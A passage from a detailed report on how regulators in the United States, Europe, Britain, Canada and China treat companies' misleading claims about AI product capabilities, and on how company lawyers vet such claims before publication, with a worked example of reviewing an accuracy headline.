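The figure would have been very hard to support. If software makes a severe error in a share *p* of its summaries, the chance of finding none in *n* randomly chosen summaries is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below *p*, a company therefore has to check about 3/*p* summaries and find no severe errors. For a rate of one in 100,000, that is about 300,000 summaries. If a nurse needs five minutes to compare each summary with the patient's record, the work would take 25,000 hours, or more than twelve years of full-time work.

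Pieces could have used software to look for errors and had people check only the summaries it flagged, but it would then have needed to know how many errors the software missed. "We found no severe errors in 5,000 summaries" would have been a much safer claim and still useful to a hospital. That result would have supported a severe error rate below about 0.06%, which is 60 times the rate Pieces advertised.

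Texas investigated one company and relied on its general consumer law. Attorneys general also have to cover everything from rent to prescription drugs, and their recent cases against AI companies have focused on harm to children. Utah, Texas and Arkansas, for example, sued Snap for describing its chatbot as safe. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging that the company endangered the public by building AI without safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times. It is unconfirmed whether the complaint also accuses OpenAI of misleading statements.

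A few states now have laws aimed at particular AI claims. Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has prohibited developers of the most advanced models from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from those models or how they manage those risks. Only the attorney general can enforce it, and a large developer can be penalized up to $1 million per violation.

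This California law covers statements that advertising law may miss, such as what a developer writes in a technical report or tells a journalist, even if the statement proposes no sale. But it applies only to risks on the scale of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, so it would not cover a false accuracy score for a customer-service assistant. It also excuses statements that the developer made in good faith and with reasonable grounds, whereas a sincere mistake can still be deceptive under Section 5.

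Another California law, in effect since January 2026, bars companies from using terms in their advertising or AI products that falsely imply that a licensed health professional is providing the care. Regulators can apply this rule to names such as "AI doctor" without having to argue about how accurate the product is.

### Claims made to investors

The SEC brought its first AI-washing cases in March 2024, against two small investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions. Delphia had said it used its clients' data to make its AI better at picking investments, but it had not done so. Global Predictions called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor". Together they paid $400,000 in penalties. Gurbir Grewal, then the SEC's head of enforcement, advised companies rushing to make claims about AI to first ask whether the claims were true or "simply aspirational".

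Because the claims were made to investors, the SEC could fine both firms for a first offense without proving that they had lied on purpose. For some violations, the SEC only has to show carelessness.

The SEC has also taken action over claims about how much of the work AI does. In January 2025 it found that Presto Automation, which sold voice systems for drive-through restaurants, had misled investors by saying its product eliminated human order-taking, when people were helping with the vast majority of orders. Presto paid no penalty, partly because it was short of money.

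That April, the SEC and federal prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, founder of a shopping app called Nate, with fraud. He had raised more than $42 million by telling investors that AI completed customers' purchases. According to the charges, the automation rate was close to zero, and workers overseas were filling in the forms. In the FTC's similar case against Growth Cave, the executives lost only money and property, but Saniger faces a possible prison sentence.

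Shareholders can sue companies, as the SEC can. Cornerstone Research, a consulting firm that tracks these cases, counted 7 shareholder class actions related to AI in 2023, 15 in 2024 and 12 in the first half of 2025. Some concern other matters, such as a company's failure to mention that AI threatened its business, so fewer are about capability claims.

An FTC case can also prompt investors to sue. Loeb & Loeb reports that after the FTC began looking into Evolv's weapon scanners, the SEC opened an investigation and shareholders filed a complaint. Evolv's settlement with the FTC included no payment, so the shareholder complaint may cost it more.

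A false claim can cost more when investors hear it because a fall in the share price affects every shareholder at once. Doximity is an example, though its claim was not about AI. The company told advertisers and investors that it had an engaged audience of doctors. When it lowered its sales forecast, its shares fell nearly 23% in a day, erasing more than $900 million in value, according to *Doximity Securities Litigation* by BLB&G, the law firm that represented the investors. They settled for $31 million, as the court's *Order Awarding Attorneys' Fees and Litigation Expenses* (2026) confirms.

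Suppose the invented transcription company from earlier has 50,000 customers who each paid $100. Refunding them all would cost $5 million. If it were also a public company worth $1 billion, and its shares fell 23% when the truth about its "97% accurate" claim came out, shareholders would lose $230 million. A settlement in the same proportion as Doximity's would cost about $8 million, more than the refunds.

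Investors pay for a company's expected future earnings, so they care about statements that an ordinary buyer might ignore. "Our agents will handle most customer calls by next year" means little to someone choosing a phone plan, but it could change an analyst's estimate of the company's profits. Shareholders in a class action can also prove reliance more easily, because courts generally presume that a false public statement affected the price of a widely traded stock, so each investor does not have to show that she read it.

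Shareholders must also meet the requirements that Tesla's investors failed to meet, such as showing that the company knew its statement was false or was reckless about it. They usually have to give specific facts suggesting this before they can see the company's internal documents. Investors are therefore less likely than a regulator to succeed against a company, but the company stands to lose much more if they do. Many AI developers are private companies, whose shares the public cannot buy, so investors cannot bring the usual class action against them.

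Apple faces both kinds of lawsuit over the same product. In June 2025 a shareholder, Eric Tucker, filed a proposed class action alleging that Apple's statements about the new Siri had hurt its share price (MacTech's *Apple to pay 250 million to settle class action lawsuit* (2026)). The customers' settlement does not cover this case, and Apple's request to dismiss it was still pending in May 2026. The Next Web's *Apple settles the consumer Siri lawsuit for $250m* argues that the shareholder case is the more serious threat, because it could force Apple to hand over internal messages about what its executives knew. Apple would have to do so only if the shareholders first persuade the judge, without those messages, that its executives probably knew the new Siri would not be ready.

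## The same claims under European, British and other national law

The FTC usually cannot fine a company for its first false claim about an AI product, but the UK's competition authority and consumer authorities in several EU countries can. These countries still seem to have fewer cases than the United States, which suggests that weak powers are not the main reason there are so few American cases.

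### How EU law treats missing evidence

The EU's main law on advertising to consumers is the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, which each member state has written into its own law. Article 6 prohibits advertising that is likely to affect a purchase and either contains false information or is likely to deceive the average consumer even if every word is correct. Several of the subjects it lists are relevant to AI products, such as availability, the results to expect from using the product, and the results of tests on it. Article 7 covers omissions. The directive allows some puffery.

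Article 12 requires member states to let their courts or authorities make a trader produce evidence that a factual claim is accurate, where that seems appropriate in the circumstances. They must also be able to treat the claim as inaccurate if the trader produces no evidence or too little. Suppose the invented transcription company sells its software to Spanish podcasters who record as a hobby. If it cannot show the Spanish authorities where its 97% comes from, they can treat the figure as inaccurate without testing the software.

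Unlike Section 5, Article 12 does not require a company to have its evidence on the day it publishes the claim, so a company that ran its first test after receiving the regulator's letter could still win if the result was 97%. In practice the difference matters little, because the FTC rarely pursues a company whose claim turns out to be true.

A bigger difference is that the directive protects only consumers. Claims made to business customers fall under the Misleading and Comparative Advertising Directive of 2006, which contains a similar power to demand evidence but does not require member states to impose fines.

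### Comparing models under EU law

The 2006 directive also governs advertisements that identify a competitor. Under Article 4, a comparison must not be misleading or denigrate the competitor. It must be objective, cover products that meet the same needs, and use only features that are material, relevant, verifiable and representative.

A launch table might show a new model beating a named rival on eight coding benchmarks. Coding ability is material and relevant to programmers, but whether the scores are verifiable depends on the tests. In *Lidl Belgium v. Colruyt* (2006), a dispute over supermarket prices, the EU's Court of Justice held that an advertiser must tell its audience where and how they can readily check the details of a comparison, or have someone check them. American law has no equivalent requirement. Under the EU rule, a public benchmark with the model settings printed beside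 each score should pass, but a score on the developer's own secret questions probably would not.

The table would also have to be representative, which is difficult if the developer ran thirty benchmarks and published only the eight that its model won. The developer could cite *Pippig v. Hartlauer* (2003), a case about an Austrian retailer that compared its prices for spectacles with an optician's. The Court of Justice held that an advertiser may choose how many comparisons to make. But a price comparison covers only the spectacles in it, while a programmer will take eight coding scores as a guide to coding in general.

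As of December 2026, there is no publicly known EU court ruling on a table of AI benchmark scores. The conditions are strict, but in most member states they have an effect only if a competitor sues. Developers who do not challenge one another before NAD have no obvious reason to sue one another in Europe.

### Cases in France, Italy and Germany

The firmest European action over an AI capability claim came in June 2025, when France's consumer protection authority, the DGCCRF, ordered Tesla's French subsidiary to stop misleading customers about its cars' ability to drive themselves. Tesla had four months to comply, after which it would owe €50,000 for each day of delay. Whether Tesla had to pay is unconfirmed.

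Italy's competition authority, which also enforces consumer law, investigated the chatbot companies DeepSeek, from China, and Mistral, from France, and the Turkish company behind Nova AI over concerns that they did not clearly warn users about hallucinations. *Italy's antitrust authority closes probes into DeepSeek, Mistral, and Nova AI* (The Next Web) reports that all three made binding commitments, and that this was the first time a European regulator had obtained specific promises of that kind from AI companies.

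The authority could have fined each company up to €10 million. Italian law also lets it accept commitments instead and close a case without deciding whether the company broke the law. The cases also concerned missing warnings, not false claims, so they do little to show how Italy would treat an invented accuracy figure. A notice that a chatbot can make mistakes does not give users its error rate, which could be one answer in ten or one in a thousand.

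In Germany, competitors and associations do most of the enforcing, and they can sue directly. CMS's *Avoiding AI-washing* explains that a company breaks German unfair-competition law if its product lacks the advertised AI functions or fails to meet the expectations its advertising creates. An association that polices unfair competition sued Tesla over the word "Autopilot" and won at first instance in a Munich court in July 2020. No German ruling from 2025 or 2026 on an AI accuracy figure is publicly known. Many German disputes end before they reach a judge, because the usual first step is a private letter demanding a signed promise to stop.

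### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act, which would repeal the 2005 directive and put its contents into a regulation that applies directly in every member state. It would also add nearly twenty obligations on matters such as manipulative website design and influencer marketing. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) argues that the main reason for switching to a regulation is that the Commission can enforce only rules that apply directly. For the largest cross-border violations, the Commission could investigate companies itself and fine them up to 6% of their worldwide turnover. At present, member states must set the maximum fine at 4% or more of turnover in the countries concerned, and only for coordinated cross-border cases.

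That would give Europe a single enforcer able to act against a large AI developer. But the Act is still a proposal, and neither the European Parliament nor the Council, which represents the member states, has taken a position. It would apply 12 months after entering into force, so it is unlikely to affect any advertisement before 2029. Its rules cover sales to consumers. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) leaves open whether the Act would protect people well enough when they use AI agents.

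### The United Kingdom's advertising regulator

The Advertising Standards Authority (ASA), an industry body like NAD, applies a code that is closer to the American rule than EU law is. Before an advertisement appears, the advertiser must hold documents that prove any claim consumers are likely to take as objective. The code also covers advertising to businesses and prohibits misleading people by exaggerating a product's "capability or performance".

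ASA's *Regulating the Illusion of Intelligence in Ads* gives the example of a diet assistant advertised as able to work out the nutrients in a meal from a photograph. Without evidence of its accuracy, the advertisement could be misleading, and also irresponsible if users ended up eating badly. According to ASA's *AI as a marketing term*, an advertiser also needs good evidence before claiming that an AI product is better than one without AI, and cannot simply blame the developer who supplied the technology.

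The ASA enforced these rules in 2026 against Maxxing, an app that uses AI to advise people on their looks. One advertisement showed a teenage boy with an attractiveness score of 39, and later a man with a score of 93. Another promised a "Glow-Up in 28 Days". The ASA thought that viewers would take the pictures as objective evidence of what the app could do, although the "before" and "after" pictures seemed to show different people. It asked the company for proof that they were genuine and typical, received no reply, and ruled the advertisements misleading. It also found them irresponsible for exploiting young people's worries about their bodies. The scores would have been weak evidence anyway, because the company that sold the advice also supplied the scoring.

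Other British rulings are related but do not directly address AI capability claims. Lewis Silkin's *ASA upholds complaints about ad for AI tool* (2026) explains that the ASA upheld complaints about an advertisement showing PixVideo, an AI video tool, removing a woman's clothing, but on grounds of harm and offence. The ASA also ruled against a robot puppy seller that, according to Osborne Clarke, could not show that the toy looked and behaved like a real dog.

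The ASA cannot fine advertisers, but it publishes its rulings, asks platforms to remove advertisements, and can refer persistent offenders to Trading Standards, the local officials who enforce consumer law. It recently told Mobilegamer.biz that companies that keep running misleading game advertisements could be referred in this way (*Fake mobile game ads*, 2026).

The number of rulings is very small compared with the number of advertisements that mention AI. *'AI' as a Marketing Term* (ASA, 2024) reports that the ASA's monitoring software found about 16,000 different advertisements using the term between July and September 2024. Around 30% of the 1,500 advertisements for established consumer products, such as phones and televisions, made a specific claim about what the AI did. That is roughly 450 testable claims in three months from a category that made up 9% of the total. The ASA did not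 check how many were true. The Maxxing ruling belongs to a wider project on advertisements for AI products, so more rulings may follow.

### Fines of up to 10% of turnover

Since 6 April 2025, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has been able to decide for itself that a company broke consumer law and fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover, as *A new age dawns for consumer protection in the UK* describes. Before then, it had to go to court. For sales to consumers, the CMA can also order refunds. The FTC can neither fine companies nor order refunds in an ordinary deception case.

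The CMA has used these powers quickly. White & Case's *Hidden fees, real consequences* covers its first decision, on hidden fees. *Direct consumer enforcement*, by Cochrane (2026), who runs the CMA's consumer protection work, reports that the agency had opened 20 investigations by October 2026. In the six months before that, it settled seven cases, imposed more than £11.8 million in fines and ordered over £2.3 million in redress. Three of the pricing cases brought in more than £6 million in fines, several times what the FTC obtained from all the sellers of actual AI products.

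None of the investigations Cochrane lists concerns whether an AI product works as advertised. The closest is the CMA's investigation of Microsoft, which raised the price of Microsoft 365 subscriptions when it added Copilot. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *UK regulator probes whether Microsoft misled 365 customers over Copilot price rises* that the CMA is examining whether Microsoft obscured a cheaper plan without Copilot. NAD had challenged Microsoft over Copilot's effect on productivity, which is much harder to measure than a price.

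The CMA also influences companies without bringing a case. When Meta launched its personal AI agent, Muse, in the UK on 24 November 2026, the CMA (2026) announced that it had been talking to Meta for several weeks and that Meta had made its terms fairer. It told suppliers of such agents that they must present them in a way that matches how they work in practice, and that their terms must be consistent with their marketing. It did not accuse Meta of wrongdoing, but said it would monitor how Muse works.

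### Canada and China

Under Canada's Competition Act, a company may not make a public claim about a product's performance unless it has based the claim on an "adequate and proper test", and the company has to prove that it did. In a 2008 case about a chimney-cleaning product, Canada's Competition Tribunal held that the test must show that the product itself causes the effect. SafelyYou would have had trouble meeting that standard with its records of falls.

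In Canada, a company can be penalised for failing to test an advertising claim properly before making it, even if the claim is true. The phone company Rogers advertised that its Chatr brand had fewer dropped calls than new competitors. An Ontario court did not find the claim false, but ordered a penalty of C$500,000 because Rogers had not properly tested it in some cities beforehand. For a company's first violation, a court can now impose up to C$10 million or three times the benefit, whichever is greater. If the court cannot work out the benefit, the limit can rise to 3% of worldwide revenue. Since June 2025, private parties have also been able to ask the Competition Tribunal for permission to bring such cases.

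These rules are well suited to AI accuracy figures. *Artificial intelligence or artificial claims*, by the Canadian law firm BCF, describes AI washing as an old trick in a modern form. It is unconfirmed whether the authorities penalized anyone for AI washing in 2025 or 2026.

China's Advertising Law bans certain words, including "best" and "highest-level". Fines run from 200,000 to 1 million yuan, or roughly $28,000 to $140,000. A developer that advertises its model as the best usually breaks the rule even if the claim is true. Guidelines from 2023 make exceptions, such as for true sales figures limited to a stated time and place. The ban is easy to enforce, but a developer can avoid it by replacing "the best model" with an accuracy figure, which may mislead customers more. China separately prohibits false advertising.

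China has also acted much faster than California on the names of driver-assistance systems. In April 2025, weeks after a fatal crash involving a Xiaomi car, the industry ministry told carmakers to stop using terms such as "autonomous driving" in advertisements for systems that need a human driver. The ministry did not have to prove that any customer was likely to misunderstand a particular advertisement. It is unconfirmed whether Chinese authorities fined any developer in 2025 or 2026 for overstating what its AI model can do.

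### Strong powers and few cases

| Enforcer | Highest fine for a first misleading claim to consumers | AI capability cases known from 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| FTC, United States | None under Section 5 alone | Most of the 13 it has filed since 2024 |
| National authorities, EU | Varies; at least 4% of turnover in the countries concerned in coordinated cases | A French order against Tesla and three Italian settlements over hallucination warnings; no fine known |
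| ASA, UK | None | One clear ruling, against Maxxing |
| CMA, UK | 10% of worldwide turnover | None |
| Courts and Competition Tribunal, Canada | C$10 million or more | Unconfirmed |
| Market regulators, China | 1 million yuan for a banned superlative | Unconfirmed |

The contrast between the FTC and the CMA strongly suggests that weak powers are not the main explanation. The CMA has had the power to fine for 20 months and has used it on gyms and furniture sellers. Proof is not a great obstacle either, since the ASA won its case against Maxxing by asking for evidence and getting none. The CMA says it is monitoring how companies market AI, but it has given priority to hidden fees and fake reviews, where it can see the problem on a web page and often calculate each customer's loss.

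Part of the gap also arises because the CMA's new power protects only consumers. By DLA Piper's count, seven of the eight most recent FTC cases over AI washing, as of May 2026, involved claims made to other businesses, so the CMA could not have fined those sellers under that power. In the ASA's sample, 68% of the AI advertisements were for products sold to businesses, so the strongest powers in Europe don't cover the largest part of the market.

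Large fines also deter only if cases are reasonably likely. Suppose a false claim earns a company extra profit equal to a share *g* of its worldwide turnover, and that the CMA, if it acts, orders a full refund and the maximum fine. The claim loses money on average only if the chance of a case is above

*g* / (*g* + 0.1).

If the claim earns 1% of turnover, the chance has to be above 9%. If it earns 10%, which is plausible for a small company with one product, the chance has to be above 50%. The ASA's sample included about 400 advertisers of consumer AI products. If the CMA had picked the targets of all 20 of its investigations at random from that group, each advertiser would have faced a 5% chance of investigation. Choosing targets well would raise the odds for the worst sellers, so a few AI cases a year could matter a good deal, but the CMA has not yet brought any.

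AI developers usually publish one launch post in English for the whole world, so the small number of cases is unlikely to mean that they behave better where fines are high.

The counts for the EU and China are minimums. The FTC announces its cases in English on one website. In the EU, the authorities and courts of 27 countries work in more than twenty languages, many judgments never appear in a public database, and private warning letters leave no public record. In China, local offices impose many of the fines, and English-language reports cover few of them. A thorough search in German or Chinese might well find rulings against small sellers of AI products, but it is much less likely to find a large fine against a well-known developer, because the international press would have reported it.

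## How companies vet marketing claims before publication

Regulators act on few misleading AI claims, so the main legal check on most of them is the company's own review before publication. Outsiders know about this review mostly from law firms' published checklists, which describe how it should work. No major AI developer appears to have published the rules its lawyers follow, and a company's exchanges with its lawyers are usually confidential.

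Axiom's *AI-Generated Marketing Content Compliance* (2026) comes closest to describing actual practice. Axiom, which supplies companies with lawyers, summarizes a webinar in which Andra Dallas of PayPal and Cory Krasnoff of Uber explained how their teams review marketing made with AI tools. The webinar didn't cover claims about AI products, but the steps are much the same. In a poll, most attendees said their organizations had no formal review process for AI-generated marketing or were still building one. Axiom gives no figures, and people whose companies lack a process are more likely to attend such a webinar. Still, many companies probably do less than the checklists recommend.

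### From draft to sign-off

Review starts when a draft reaches the legal team. Krasnoff's team at Uber keeps a list of eight or nine high-risk subjects, such as regulated products and vulnerable people. A human lawyer must read any draft that touches one of them, and other drafts can move faster. Dallas wants every request in one system, because approvals scattered across email and Slack leave no record to show a regulator. Attendees' most common complaint was that marketing teams involve lawyers too late. By then a demonstration video may already exist, and a lawyer can do little except add a caption.

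The lawyer then lists the claims in the draft, including the implied ones. Lustigman and Greenbaum's *Substantiate Your AI Claims Before They Become AI-Washing Challenges* (2026) advises asking what a reasonable customer would understand each statement to mean. For example, "AI-powered customer service" may suggest that software answers customers by itself, when it only proposes replies for employees to check. Venable's *Advertising Law Tool Kit* (2026), written mainly for sellers of health and consumer products, adds that pictures, graphics and testimonials can imply unintended claims.

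Next, the lawyer looks in the substantiation file for evidence behind each claim. For "95% accurate", Lustigman and Greenbaum would ask how the company measured accuracy, on what data and under what conditions. For "more accurate than human reviewers", they would also ask who the reviewers were. Venable asks whether any studies contradict the ones the company relies on. Outside test reports need the same scrutiny. According to Loeb & Loeb, the FTC alleged that Evolv, the weapon-scanner company, helped design a third party's test and removed unfavorable findings from the report without saying so.

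Lustigman and Greenbaum recommend recording seven things for each important claim: its exact wording, where the company uses it, the product or feature it describes, the evidence for it, any material limitations, the person responsible, and the date of the last review. Where a claim is used is easy to neglect, but a company that withdraws a figure needs that record to find it in every sales deck as well as on the home page.

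If the evidence doesn't support the whole claim, the company can narrow the wording, disclose the limit or drop the claim, though it doesn't have to disclose every limit. Microsoft advertised Copilot as working "seamlessly" across a user's data, but Mon reports in *AI Is Amazing. Your Ads About It Still Have to Be True* that users of its Business Chat feature needed manual steps to get the results that Copilot produces inside a particular Office app. NAD recommended that Microsoft disclose material limits like this one, but did not ask it to disclose limits that NAD considered immaterial. Loeb & Loeb advises companies to fix the headline rather than the footnote.

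Before a company markets a feature, Loeb & Loeb wants both the product team and the lawyers to confirm that the feature works as described. The engineers' approval matters because a lawyer usually cannot tell whether test questions leaked into the training data. Claims also need checking after publication. Dallas says AI tools already do well at tedious yes-or-no work such as site checking, which could include confirming that a disclosure still appears on every page.

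### What the lawyer weighs

Legal reviewers may treat two claims differently even when the evidence for both is equally good. Suppose a company has tested its assistant on 200 examples each of drafting emails and spotting payroll errors, with equally good results. A lawyer might approve a claim about the emails but ask for a larger test before approving one about payroll, because a missed payroll error can leave employees unpaid. The Pfizer factors support this distinction because they include the consequences of a false claim.

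The lawyer also considers who is likely to object. DLA Piper's *Advertising dispute trends to watch in 2026* (2026) names regulators, competitors and consumers, and describes NAD challenges as increasingly strategic. Competitors bring most of NAD's cases, so claiming that a rival's product is worse carries more risk than only praising the company's own.

A lawyer may accept more risk for the lead line of a national campaign than for a sentence in a newsletter. Dallas said that a risk PayPal's lawyers accepted for a money-transfer campaign might be unacceptable for a cryptocurrency campaign. An AI reviewing tool cannot learn such distinctions unless someone writes down each decision, she added, and neither can the lawyer who takes over her job.

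Venable's checklist includes the question of whether a claim fits the company's "overall risk tolerance". This question comes after those about evidence, so Venable presumably means it as a reason to drop some claims the company could support. In a hurried review, it could also become a reason to publish weak claims that nobody is likely to challenge. Lawyers have some incentive to be lenient. Axiom warns that marketing teams will go around lawyers who take too legal a view, and both speakers wanted to treat each review as a path to "yes".

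### Model versions, unreleased features and resellers

A company that builds on another developer's model needs timely notice of updates, because an update can make a claim outdated. Lustigman and Greenbaum suggest contracts that require suppliers to provide test reports and give notice of material changes. They also warn against treating a supplier's marketing as evidence. The simplest precaution is to record the model version beside each claim, so that an update prompts a new check.

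A footnote to a benchmark chart should give the model version, the settings, the test date and the source of any competitor's score.

For features that are not ready, Fleischaker distinguishes "we are working on" from present-tense claims, which need evidence that they are true now. NAD eventually accepted Apple's wording, which stated directly under each forthcoming Siri feature that the feature would be "available with a future software update".

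Words such as "always" and "automatically" also need checking. Samsung advertised that its refrigerator "automatically recognizes" food, so that owners "always know" what is inside. According to Mon, it recognized 37 items, and only if they were in the main compartment and either unpackaged or in clear containers. Samsung agreed to drop the claims.

Demonstration videos should go through review too. NAD suggested that the on-screen note in Google's Gemini video, "sequences shortened throughout", was not enough. Loeb & Loeb advise lawyers to check for curated prompts, selected outputs and edited response times before a video goes live.

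If a company puts the approved wording on its product page but leaves last year's figure in the sales kit, resellers will repeat the old figure to their customers. Fleischaker advises companies to review the materials they supply to resellers, because the FTC has charged suppliers as well as sellers. Lustigman and Greenbaum raise a similar concern about salespeople and executives giving interviews, who may each exaggerate the same feature a little.

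### Confident marketing and cautious terms of service

The terms of service for an AI product are often much more modest than its advertising. In the Copilot terms of use that took effect on 24 October 2025, Microsoft (2025) wrote that Copilot "is for entertainment purposes only", told users not to rely on it for important advice, and disclaimed any warranty. *Microsoft put the same disclaimer on Copilot that a psychic uses* (Android Authority, April 2026) contrasted this with Microsoft's heavy promotion of Copilot for business.

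TechRound reported that a Microsoft spokesperson called the phrase "legacy language" from Copilot's origins as a search companion in Bing and said the next update would change it. ITPro also reported that Microsoft had confirmed the terms needed updating. As of December 2026, it is unconfirmed whether Microsoft has changed them.

The contradiction is narrower than the headlines suggested. The terms cover the consumer versions of Copilot and generally exclude Microsoft 365 Copilot, the office product whose productivity figures NAD examined. But Microsoft calls both products Copilot, and few people who see an advertisement for the office product will know that the consumer versions come under a different contract.

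Companies write cautious terms to limit what a disappointed user can win in a lawsuit. Microsoft's terms also refer American users to an arbitration clause and a waiver of class actions. Such terms don't bind the FTC, NAD or a competitor, none of which is a party to the contract. Cautious terms can hurt a company that advertises boldly, since an opponent can quote them as evidence that the company doubted its own product.

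A lawyer should therefore compare the draft advertisement with the product's terms of use. A disclaimer such as "Copilot can make mistakes" is compatible with an accuracy figure from a proper test, but "for entertainment purposes only" contradicts any serious claim about using the product for work.

### Speaking before a share listing

A company preparing to sell shares to the public in the United States must also follow the Securities Act of 1933, which bars it from offering shares before it publicly files a registration statement. An "offer" can include publicity that stirs up interest in the shares. Lawyers call a breach gun-jumping. The SEC can delay the sale, and buyers may be able to demand their money back. Google's founders gave *Playboy* an interview that appeared shortly before the company's listing in 2004, and Google added the full text to its prospectus.

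The limits loosen in stages, according to Financial Samurai's *The IPO Quiet Period Explained*, by a former bank employee who is not a lawyer and has money in funds that own Anthropic shares. A company may make oral offers and circulate a preliminary prospectus once it has filed publicly. A further 25-day period applies after trading begins. Even the strictest stage has exceptions, such as private talks to sound out large institutional investors, which companies have been allowed to hold since 2019.

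Ordinary product marketing can also continue under Rule 169, an SEC exemption for factual business information and product advertising of the kind a company already publishes for its customers. An AI developer that has always put benchmark tables in its launch posts can probably keep doing so. A forecast that its next model will double revenue would not qualify, so the rules restrict claims about the future much more than claims about current products.

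Two AI developers announced confidential filings in June 2026. Anthropic's announcement was two short paragraphs that gave no price or number of shares and cited Rule 135, which permits a bare announcement. In August it disclosed that its annualized revenue had passed $65 billion, without giving a forecast or mentioning the offering. Financial Samurai attributes both statements to careful lawyers, which seems right, though Anthropic has not explained its wording.

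Financial Samurai also thought that by late August Anthropic had lost an exemption for statements made more than 30 days before a public filing. Anthropic filed on 26 October, so the exemption lasted until late September. But a company that doesn't know its filing date may have to act as if the 30 days have already begun.

The rules did not stop Anthropic from discussing the dangers of AI. Days after the June filing, it published a post suggesting that the world might benefit from slower AI development if other developers agreed and someone could enforce the deal, according to Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026). Critics call such warnings "doom marketing", but proposing to slow the company's main business is an unusual way to attract investors.

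OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was also fairly open. In June he told staff that he expected the company to go public within a year, and the message reached the press (Bloomberg Law, *Altman Sees OpenAI Going Public Within the Next Year*, 2026). In September he publicly called going public "ill-advised" (Randall, *Anthropic, OpenAI IPO paths diverge as firms sound alarm bells for civilization*, 2026).

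Lawyers have the most control over the prospectus. If it contains a materially false or misleading statement, the company can owe money to people who bought the shares, even if nobody intended to mislead them. The statutory protection for forecasts, which helped Tesla against its shareholders, does not cover an initial public offering. Before the filing, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) raised the question of how Anthropic's lawyers would describe the risk that AI might end civilization.

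The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) thinks Anthropic played down existential risk in its IPO filing. He writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company mentions the risk briefly and tries to sound as normal as possible. This is one reader's opinion, and companies have a legal incentive to disclose risks, because shareholders sue over those left out. Anthropic did disclose some unusual risks, including that its safety positions could bring "disproportionate regulatory action", as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*. The lawyers probably influenced the document's tone more than its list of risks.

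Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November (McQue, 2026, *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?*), so the 25-day period should end around 14 December.

### One sentence, step by step

Suppose a startup sells bookkeeping software to small businesses, and its marketing team submits this headline for legal review: "Our agent does your accounts with 99 percent accuracy, better than any competitor." The lawyer separates it into three claims and compares each with the evidence on file.

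| Words in the draft | What a shop owner may understand | What the file contains | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| "does your accounts" | All the bookkeeping, including payroll and tax, without help | The agent sorts bank transactions and drafts a monthly report, which the owner approves | Name the two tasks |
| "with 99 percent accuracy" | The accounts are almost always right | A September 2026 test of version 3 on 20,000 transactions from 40 American businesses | Keep the figure, with its conditions |
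| "better than any competitor" | The company tested every major rival and won | A March comparison with older versions of two rivals | Cut |

The 99% figure excludes 1,200 of the 20,000 test transactions, which the agent passed to a person to check. The agent sorted 18,612 of the other 18,800 correctly, which is 99% of those but only 93% of all 20,000. The 93% is the share it sorted correctly without help.

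The owner may also misunderstand what 99% means for a month's accounts. For a shop with 300 transactions a month, the agent would sort about 282. If each has a 1% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, the chance of a month without mistakes is 0.99^282, or about 6%. The lawyer should also ask where the 188 errors occurred. If most came from a few restaurants, the figure would mislead restaurant owners.

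The lawyer then grades the risk. Mistakes in accounts can lead to a wrong tax bill, so the headline deserves a full review. The comparison is the claim most likely to be challenged, but it may also be the one marketing values most. The lawyer can therefore suggest keeping it if the company tests the current versions of the main rivals on the same transactions and treats transactions passed to a person the same way for every product. Until then, the company should leave the comparison out.

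This version could be published:

> Our agent sorts your bank transactions and drafts a monthly report for you to approve. In our September 2026 test of version 3, on 20,000 transactions from 40 US small businesses, it passed 6% to a person to check and sorted 99% of the rest correctly.

The first sentence names only tasks the agent performs and tells the owner she still has to approve the result. The second puts the 6% beside the 99%, so a reader cannot see the better number without the other.

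Marketing will say this is too long for a billboard, so the lawyer could drop the figures and approve "Sorts your bank transactions, ready for your approval." She should reject "Flags every mistake for you to check", because the agent got 188 transactions wrong without flagging them.

Before publication, an engineer confirms that the company did not train the agent on the test transactions, and the lawyer and the head of marketing sign off. The company also withdraws the old sales deck and sends the new text to the accountants who resell the agent. When version 4 comes out, the company has to repeat the test or remove the figures. The description of the two tasks can stay if the agent still does them.

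## What legal review does to the claims companies publish

Legal review made the bookkeeping company's headline longer, narrower and easier to check, but the company and its conscientious lawyer were invented. Review of real marketing could make claims more accurate, vaguer or rarer, or all three at once.

Suppose a company drafts 100 factual claims, of which 70 are true and 30 are false. Its lawyer strikes every claim that has no test on file, which removes 25 of the false claims and 20 of the true ones. The company publishes the other 55, of which 50 are true. The share of true claims has risen from 70% to 91%, but buyers no longer see 20 true claims. If the marketing team fills the space with slogans, the advertising also becomes vaguer.

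No AI developer is known to have published such a count. The closest evidence comes from the 1970s, when the FTC began requiring advertisers to have evidence for a claim before making it.

### The substantiation program of the 1970s

The FTC expected the people preparing an advertisement to know about the evidence for it. Richard Herzog, an FTC official, explained in 1976 that documents forgotten in the corporate basement did not count, nor did knowledge that employees had never passed on to the people preparing the ad. Companies therefore needed someone to bring the evidence and the copy together before publication, which is much of what legal review does now. Studies of the program show how it affected advertising, but not what happened inside the companies.

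*Advertising Substantiation and Advertiser Response* (Healey and Kassarjian, 1983) is a content analysis of magazine advertisements, meaning that it sorts and counts their claims. This method can show whether claims became rarer or vaguer, but not whether they became more accurate.

*FTC regulatory activity and the information content of advertising* (Abernethy and Franke, 1998) pooled studies of more than 66,000 American advertisements. The advertisements contained significantly fewer objective claims between 1971 and 1981, when the FTC was strict, than between 1982 and 1992, when it was more lenient. Unusual studies, other American trends and global economic conditions did not seem to explain the difference.

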